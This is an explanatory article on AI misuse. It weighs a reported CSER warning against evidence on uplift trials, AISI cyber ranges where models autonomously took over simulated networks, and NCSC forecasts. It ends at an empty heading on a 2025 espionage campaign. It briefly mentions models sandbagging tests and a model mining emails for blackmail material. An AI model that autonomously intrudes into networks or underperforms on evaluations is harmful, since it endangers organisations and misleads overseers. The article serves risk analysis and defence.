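# The Cambridge CSER report of June 2026 on AI in the hands of criminals, terrorists and hostile states

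## What is the report, and what does it warn of?

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies risks "that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse", according to its website. Its research covers biology, the environment and artificial intelligence. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started it in 2012 to seek ways of preventing global catastrophes (Physics Today, 2026). Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, a leading AI company.

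A warning that bears CSER's name and the date June 2026 is that increasingly capable AI could strengthen criminals, terrorist groups and hostile states (governments that attack or undermine other countries) through cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud, and biological and chemical threats. It calls for governments and technology companies to strengthen their safety measures, but does not list any. Web and news searches in five languages found neither the report's full text nor any coverage of it, though they did not reach CSER's own website. No author, method or figures are therefore known.

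Fraud is an odd concern for a centre that studies human extinction, because it ruins people but no plausible amount of it would end a civilisation, as a pathogen might. Rees told Physics Today that building a nuclear weapon can be spotted, whereas "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen", and that he worries about how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance. CSER was working on the problem well before the present generation of AI. In 2017 it brought policy-makers and academics together to discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. They concluded, among other things, that the science moves too fast for treaty bodies to keep up.

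The four threats involve the same kind of person, but the size of the harm and the evidence for it vary enormously. Each claim needs its own test, because proof that AI has made scams cheaper would be very weak evidence that it helps anyone to make a pathogen.

### An older report with much the same message

The June 2026 warning closely resembles *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which CSER and several partners published in February 2018. The University of Cambridge's publicity for the 2018 report, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, describes 26 experts who fear misuse of AI by "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists". These are the same three kinds of attacker, though "rogue state" is an older and more partisan term for a hostile state. The publicity also includes a call for governments and corporations worldwide to act. Its examples are automated hacking, propaganda by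 bots and fake video, and impersonation using synthetic speech, so it covers cyberattacks and disinformation, and to some extent fraud.

The old report could easily have been given a new date, because some web pages about it are undated. Cambridge's page shows no date, calls the report "newly-published" and quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, on "the next five to ten years". A notice on the blog of CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, is also undated. News coverage of the report has stayed online too. Insurance Journal's *Artificial Intelligence Raises Real Risks from Malicious Hackers, Rogue States* (2018) dates the story to 21 February 2018, the day the report came out. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Malicious Use of AI Could Pose Security Risks* is nearly identical and describes the study as new and "published on Wednesday". Someone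 who read that sentence years later without seeing the article's date could mistake the study for a recent one.

This explanation does not account for the biological and chemical threats, the gravest items on the June 2026 list, because Cambridge's publicity for the 2018 report does not mention them. The closest match in the coverage is a line in Verdict about attackers using AI to develop weapons that harm victims on a larger scale. Someone summarising the story years later could have stretched that line to cover these threats, or added them because they had since become a standard worry, but this is a guess.

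The warning probably still comes from a recirculated account of the 2018 report. That report made international news the day it appeared, and a similarly important one from the same centre in 2026, when interest in AI was far greater, should have left some trace. This isn't proof, because CSER may have issued a short paper that the press ignored.

The warning's date affects how to read it. In 2018 it was a forecast, and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave it five to ten years, which means 2023 to 2028, so most of that time has passed. If it was made in June 2026, it would have been closer to a description of things already under way. The claims are the same either way, so evidence up to December 2026 is relevant to them even if it isn't settled who made them and when.

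A July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich on how Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, uses AI also came from Cambridge, but from a different body within the university, so it is no substitute for the missing CSER text. Juelich has since written an article on the same subject for the website Lawfare, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026).

### What counts as misuse

The report's warning concerns only misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes one example, in which a fraudster clones the voice of a company's director to get a payment made. The warning does not cover system failures, in which an AI system causes harm against its user's wishes, and which need different remedies. For example, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps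 with tools such as a browser or a command line, might wipe its owner's files while tidying them.

This makes it less speculative than many warnings about AI, and one can take it seriously without believing that superhuman AI is on its way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* sorts opinion on AI into three camps: those who think it is overhyped, those who see a powerful but manageable technology, and those who expect systems that may escape human control. The first camp worries about fraud, among other things. The second counts the spread of capability to a wider set of actors among its main risks, which is close to CSER's point.

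The main public evidence on the subject is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is a 200-page review by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and was released on 3 February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries and organisations, according to techUK (2026), in *The release of the international AI safety report 2026*.

Much of that evidence concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One of them shows why misuse is hard to prevent. In April 2026, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The ability to find such flaws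 helps the people who maintain this software fix them, but it would also help criminals break in. An ability that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use, and a developer often cannot remove the dangerous use without losing the beneficial one.

Anthropic instead restricted access to the model, giving it at first to a consortium of organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Restricting access is one kind of safeguard, meaning a measure that stops or detects harmful use of a model. Other safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious behaviour.

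Most of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run it privately and alter it. The company then has no account to monitor, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. Companies would therefore have to respond to a call for stronger safety measures in different ways. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards after trouble appears, but one that publishes the weights has to do nearly all of its safety work beforehand because it cannot recall the copies.

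### The month of the warning

If CSER did publish in June 2026, its report appeared around the same time as other responses to AI risk. By 4 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary pre-release testing of frontier models with catastrophic cyber capabilities, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily (2026). The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), published on 5 June, reported that AI severely threatens finance, information technology and national security. It was based on a survey of 272 AI experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community, which the university's researchers ran with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

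On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as X-Risk Daily reported. By then, governments had begun to act, at least on cyberattacks.

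## How does AI make an attacker more capable?

Uplift is the usual measure of how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A chatbot that recites a textbook provides no uplift to someone who could have found and followed the same textbook in a library, but one that explains the textbook may provide a lot to someone who had found it and couldn't follow it.

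*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that organisations define "uplift" differently. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses it for help that AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, without comparing human performance.

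AI can supply an attacker with knowledge or with skilled labour, for example by writing a program the attacker could not have written. It can also make an attack faster and cheaper, and repeat it against many more targets. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) sorts such gains into capability uplift, which enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks.

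Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate expected harm by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. A 50% rise in each factor would therefore make the expected harm about five times as large. In their models of nine kinds of cyberattack, no single factor accounted for most of the uplift. However, human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine, while language models simulating experts estimated the rest. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

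### The price of a message

Most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley argues that this is because an attack for money has to bring in more on average than it costs, counting the failures, and tailoring an attack to each victim takes a lot of work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and a colleague, gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

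AI changes this calculation by lowering the cost of each attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.5% of recipients fall for a fraudster's tailored messages and each victim loses $500. The expected return on a message is 0.005 × $500, or $2.50. If a person researches each recipient and writes the message at a cost of $4, the fraudster loses an average of $1.50 per message. If AI does the same work for $0.05, the fraudster makes an average of $2.45. If people grow warier and only 0.2% respond, the expected return falls to $1, but the AI-written message is still profitable. It breaks even at one victim per 10,000 recipients, compared with one per 125 for the $4 message.

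A fraudster whose messages cost little hardly needs to choose targets. Herley thought the difficulty of choosing did much to keep people safe, because nobody can tell from outside who will fall for a scam, and the cost of trying the wrong people uses up the gains from the right ones.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to hacking. Attackers used to choose between putting a lot of effort into one rich target and using the same crude attack on millions. A language model can tailor the attack to each victim, even when there are many. As a demonstration, the researchers had a model go through the emails of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company. Without human help, it found that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use. The researchers also point out that a model's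 mistakes do little to protect victims. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the takings.

The calculation above leaves out turning access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule can be used once or twice before the transactions start to fail, and according to Herley, thieves are limited by how many mules they can recruit rather than how many passwords they can steal. If the fraudster in the example had enough mules for 100 thefts a month, 20,000 messages would use them up, and another million would earn nothing more.

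### The hardest step

Mules are a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole attack however well the rest goes. In another invented case, an attack has ten steps that must all work, each with an 80% chance of success regardless of the others. The chance that all ten work is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, that rises to about 35%, so a small improvement at every step more than triples the attacker's chance of success.

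Now suppose one of the ten steps has a 5% chance of success and AI doesn't help with it. Even if the other nine become certain, the attack succeeds only 5% of the time. Raising that one step from 5% to 50% would make the attack ten times as likely to succeed, whatever the attacker's chances at the other nine. A model's performance on the hardest step is therefore a much better guide to its danger than its average performance over all the steps.

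Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their evaluation around this idea. They used records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to identify seven typical kinds of attack, and then looked for the stages that require the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. AI that does part of that work removes a bigger obstacle than AI that corrects the spelling in an email.

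The ten-step calculation is also based on a single attempt. Someone attacking a computer can often try again a minute later. If a step has a 5% chance of success, twenty tries give about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, as long as the failures don't alert the defender. Someone making a chemical weapon loses materials and time with each failure, and risks poisoning or arrest. So a bottleneck protects better against physical attacks than against online ones.

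### How to measure uplift

Any test of uplift needs a baseline, meaning what the same person could do without AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing AI alone, people with AI, and people with only ordinary tools such as web search. They measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means AI gave no help. If nobody can do a task without AI but somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite, and they would give such a result the highest level of scrutiny. The ratio can mislead if it is reported without the baseline. An increase in success rate from 1% to 5% is fivefold and one from 40% to 80% is only twofold, but the second adds ten times as many successes.

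The baseline is also changing, because many everyday tools now include AI and a control group can easily use it. A company deciding whether to release a model will compare it with what people already have. That is reasonable for one decision, but if each model makes attackers slightly more capable than the last did, the total increase may be large, and only a comparison with no AI would reveal it.

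The cheapest kind of test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions for the model. A company can run one on every new version, and it shows fairly well whether the model has the relevant knowledge. A poor score is some reassurance, although models sometimes underperform on purpose in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Even if a model scores well, a beginner using it might not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the practical work.

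Other tests involve people but have no comparison group. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize such exercises for ending as soon as the harmful text appears and rarely checking what a motivated person could have done with a web search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in an early classroom exercise, where chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information but nobody did the exercise without a chatbot. Tests like these can show that a model will produce something dangerous, but they can't measure the uplift.

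A randomised controlled trial can measure how much AI helps an attacker. It assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, so any difference between the groups should be due to the AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people, run at RAND for the AI Security Institute. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them.

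This is only weak evidence that AI is of little help to hackers. The researchers divided 157 people by skill and by access to AI, so the groups were small. If everyone fails in both groups, the completion rate is the same whether the model was useless or helped with every step but the last. Half the participants with AI also ran into refusals, which would be much less of a problem for a criminal using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By the time RAND published it in May, Anthropic had already announced a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field it is worse to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. They would therefore not accept "no significant difference" as a sign of safety, and would require researchers to show that the effect is below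 a limit set in advance.

The study by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with little or no relevant training wrote attack plans using either a search engine or a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The experts sometimes judged the instructions in the AI-assisted plans to be as good as a specialist's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Evidently a model can give expert-level instruction without producing a much better plan than a search engine would. Some participants also spent a second day using the model to improve plans they had written without it. No group revised its plans without AI, so part of any improvement may have come from the extra day. A high grade for a plan also doesn't show that its writer could build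 a working weapon.

Results also depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. These tasks were done at a computer, so the findings don't show how much AI helps novices in a laboratory.

Even a large and careful trial has to use stand-ins for attackers. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, observes, so they have to guess which traits of a terrorist matter. If they use employees of AI companies, the participants may be more technically sophisticated than many real attackers. Timing is also a problem. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies.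 One said that a study measures how well people use AI now, whereas a decision to release a model depends on how well they will use it after a few years of practice.

### What criminals, terrorists and states lack

Most criminals are after money, so they want cheaper attacks, but they usually lack the time and skilled help that would make them cheaper. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how much AI would help different attackers over the following two years. It expected the least skilled to gain the most in tricking people into giving up passwords or access, though "from low base", and to gain nothing in moving from one computer to others inside a network. A novice could therefore break into a computer more often but still not know how to reach the rest of the network. Organised groups already know how, and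 the NCSC expected them to sell AI tools to novices.

States vary too much to treat as one kind of attacker. The NCSC put the most capable states in a separate category and grouped the rest with organised crime. A weaker state may lack specialists, and AI could supply some of the expertise it can't recruit. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI would add little for a strong state, because it already had the resources it needed and models were worse than expert humans at finding flaws in software. The second reason no longer holds, given what Mythos Preview could do a year later. Even the best intelligence agency has a limited number of people who can find a zero-day, so it stands to gain from AI that can do the same work.

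Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping the least skilled attackers most. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift from the AI of late 2025, but otherwise an attacker's skill was a poor predictor of the size of the gain.

Terrorists are the hardest to assess. They don't need an attack to make a profit, so lower costs matter less to them, and what they lack depends on the weapon. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder, and a chatbot can't provide it. For chemical and biological weapons, many starting materials are readily available, and the laboratory technique is the difficult and sometimes dangerous part. Non-state groups have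 nevertheless made and used sarin, a nerve agent. AI that teaches laboratory technique might therefore help such groups, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still difficult to tell how much material barriers hold them back.

### Ability without skill

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that AI separates skill from ability, which used to go together. In 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. There was some bravado in this, but breaking into systems did require skill. Later, "script kiddies", who understood little, ran tools that others had written. Schneier says a person can now have AI attack a network while giving it hardly any instructions.

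Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives. Schneier thinks they rarely use this knowledge to do harm because the long training that gives them the skill also instils a code of ethics. AI gives people the advice without the training or the ethics that come with it. He also doesn't expect safeguards to hold for long, because he considers small open models "just as good as" the leading companies' own. That is an overstatement, since Rescorla puts the best Chinese open-weight models roughly six months to a year behind, but a delay of that length doesn't weaken Schneier's argument much.

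One reader of Schneier's blog suggested that long training works mainly as a filter, because teachers fail students who seem dangerous and impulsive people seldom finish the course. This makes little difference to Schneier's argument, because someone who skips the training by using AI also skips the filter. Another reader objected that libraries are full of information about poisons, yet most people couldn't get "from page to poisoning". If anything, this supports Schneier's argument, because AI is especially good at explaining difficult texts to beginners.

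AI probably does little to increase killing in general, because anyone who wants to kill can already find a way, and murder seems to be rare because few people want to commit it. AI could matter much more for fraud, where plenty of people have the motive, and for mass killing, where a single person with more ability could do far more damage. Motive may also depend partly on ability, because people give up on projects that look hopeless. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

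The need for organisation and materials is a more serious objection to Schneier's argument, because he lists hacking alongside poisoning, bioweapons and blowing up bridges. If an attack is carried out entirely in software, AI can in principle do every step, and he is right that skill is ceasing to be a barrier. An attack with a bomb or a pathogen also involves steps that advice can't complete, such as obtaining the material and handling it for weeks without an accident or an arrest. The impulsive people whom medical school would have weeded out may well give up at that stage too.

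## How cheap and how capable are AI-run cyberattacks?

A break-in to a company's network has several stages. The attacker looks for a target and its weak points, then gets into one computer, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a program connected to the internet. From there the attacker moves from machine to machine, collecting more passwords and gaining an administrator's powers. With control of the network, the attacker can copy the company's data, or encrypt it and demand a ransom.

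Spreading through a company's network takes skill because every network is laid out differently, and an intruder has to work out the layout from inside. In 2024 the NCSC expected that AI would not help novices do this for the next two years. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a leading model can now carry out a whole attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen, an American contractor, has a business interest in the threat, so tests by a body without one are better evidence.

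### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, and its designers included a vulnerable route for the model to find. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to MindStudio's *Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Pass the 'Last Ones' Cyberattack Benchmark*, though AISI's earlier estimate was 14 hours.

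AISI first ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It gave each a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that companies charge for. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same improvement, so making further progress by spending alone quickly gets expensive. The best single run completed 22 steps.

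Those results fit the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found in February that long attacks still needed human help. On simulated networks, that changed in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

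*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and never finished Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could be luck. Even at a 30% success rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if nobody notices the failures.

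### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. This time AISI planted no weak route.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that guards individual machines. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the research section but gave no advice on how.

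GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 of the runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour to run, so the attack became cheaper mainly because the newer model finished sooner.

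Headlines tended to give a lower figure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but this was the fastest of the twelve runs. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it.

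AISI has not published a figure for how long a human expert would take on Zero Energy. Even if the expert took only 20 hours, the estimate for the much easier Last Ones, the work would cost $2,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. That is about twelve times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

How the models got in may matter more than the price. Both Astra models did original security research, which AISI had never before seen models do in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They are therefore not limited to repeating known techniques, which are of little use against a company that has fixed the known flaws.

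Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, nearly all the participants failed the harder attacks even with the help of 2025 AI. But they had to do much of the work themselves, whereas someone running GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards would only have to state a goal. Astra could therefore help a novice enormously, because a novice working alone would almost certainly never break in.

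Twelve successes out of twelve don't show that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 90% would get the same score more than a quarter of the time. More importantly, all twelve runs were against the same network, and the model might have failed every time against a different one.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate set of tests, which measured how often models found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. These tests are more relevant to breaking into a system than to spreading to others. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each level. Since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the labels are probably a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

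Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw none succeed against a fully hardened target. A model that beat AISI's hardest network still failed against the best-protected real products, so targets described as "hardened" evidently vary widely in difficulty.

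### What the test networks leave out

The most important thing missing from Zero Energy was a security team to watch for intruders and try to throw them out, though software on the machines could respond automatically. The test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access for weeks or do serious damage. AISI also ended each run once the model had control, so it didn't test the last stage, in which an attacker takes or encrypts the data. That stage is probably easy for someone with an administrator's powers, unless a person notices the data leaving.

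The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but they would also have to respond in time. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. A bank whose staff watch its network all night might well stop it, but a small manufacturer whose only IT employee had gone home for the weekend probably wouldn't.

AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems that should have been accessible only after breaking into other machines. The models still had no login details, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can spread through a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

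Other features made the attack easier than it might be at a well-run company. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked patches (corrections to software) issued since September 2026. On the other hand, the network had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, both of which real intruders exploit. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

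AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a human guiding the model could improve the results. That is true of what the models can do inside the range, but the findings are neither a floor nor a ceiling for attacks on real companies, where a competent security team could push the success rate well below 100%.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) covers the period up to 2028. In NCSC assessments, each term for likelihood stands for a fixed range of probabilities. "Likely" means roughly 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

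The agency's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, contains two forecasts rated "highly likely" (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The first is that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power or water. The second is that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then. Both forecasts are fairly easy to fulfil. A single ransomware attack would fulfil the first, even if it did little damage, and a state could fulfil the second by using AI for dull work such as sorting stolen documents.

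In June, the NCSC made a broader forecast with a lower probability. It judged it "likely" (a 55% to 75% chance) that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. That probability now looks too low, because the forecast came before the Zero Energy results and by November the NCSC was already reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses.

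NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC went further. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the agency's view that the newest models might be able to break into "a proportion" of British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its recommended standards. It called this "possible – perhaps likely". The agency also warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Its wording is hard to use because "possible" isn't on its own likelihood scale and "a proportion" could mean 2% of companies or 40%. In its much clearer accompanying advice, the NCSC says that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out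 of date.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Every ability described so far is also useful to defenders. Whether AI that finds software flaws helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) depends largely on what happens after it finds a flaw.

Defenders are finding more flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, cites Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that major technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. The British government also tried frontier models on its own networks in a pilot planned to last four weeks. It extended the pilot to live systems, where the models found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

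AISI ran a similar exercise on a copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for badly configured settings, and found and fixed several real problems. Models make a company safer if it uses them this way before attackers find the same problems.

A fix protects only those who install it. Publishing one can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the corrected program with the old version to find the flaw. As an invented example, suppose attackers need 10 days after a fix appears to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a company takes 14 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 7, the company is exposed for 6 days, even though it installs fixes twice as fast. It would have to install the fix within 5 days to get back to 4 days of exposure.

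This is why the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours, though many take far longer. Even state-linked attackers, who could presumably use more sophisticated methods, often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists.

Installing every patch within hours is risky because a bad update can break the system it is supposed to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Companies test updates first to avoid such failures, but testing takes time, and a hospital may do harm either by installing an untested patch or by leaving a known flaw unfixed.

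NCSC staff have differed in whether they emphasise AI's benefits to attackers or to defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. He cited a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, which begins with the claim that all offensive problems are technical. Defenders also have to persuade people, because someone must approve the budget, agree to the downtime and take the blame if it goes wrong. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a server, the attacker loses one target, but a defender's agent that does the same causes the outage it was meant to prevent.

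Six weeks later, the annual review said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network, can monitor it and can change it. It also warned that this advantage is "not a given" and depends on investment and direction. This is compatible with Chismon's view of what defenders can do with AI now, since the review was describing what they could do if they organised themselves well.

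In the longer run, AI will probably favour defenders of some targets and attackers of others. A software company can have AI search a new program for flaws before anyone uses it, which should leave attackers with fewer to find. But nobody does this for a factory controller whose maker has stopped issuing updates. AI makes outdated systems like this easier to attack, and it doesn't make them easier to repair. In 2025 the NCSC thought there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't.

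### Which attacks have become cheap?

Unlike Zero Energy, most successful attacks in Britain in the year to August 2026 relied on known flaws, stolen passwords or tricking people. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through applications open to the public, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote-access services. AI doesn't have to do original research to help with any of these. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers already combine freely available hacking tools with cheap open-weight models. The claim that AI has made attacks cheaper and widely accessible therefore holds for routine ones.

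For sophisticated attacks, the median cost of using the model was $168 per attempt, which would deter almost nobody, even if a criminal needed twenty attempts to get one success. But AISI used versions of the models without their cyber safeguards, which OpenAI does not offer to the general public. A criminal would have to get round the safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

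The NCSC cites AISI reporting that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models able to finish The Last Ones would have arrived between August and October 2026. Rescorla's longer estimate, of six months to a year, would put them between October 2026 and April 2027. Anyone who can rent enough computing power may therefore already be able to attack a small, weakly defended network, and an attack like the one on Zero Energy could become possible within the year. By then, well-run companies will have installed the patches that Zero Energy's machines lacked, but many other companies won't have.

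## How are criminals and states using AI in cyberattacks?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

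### The espionage campaign of 2025

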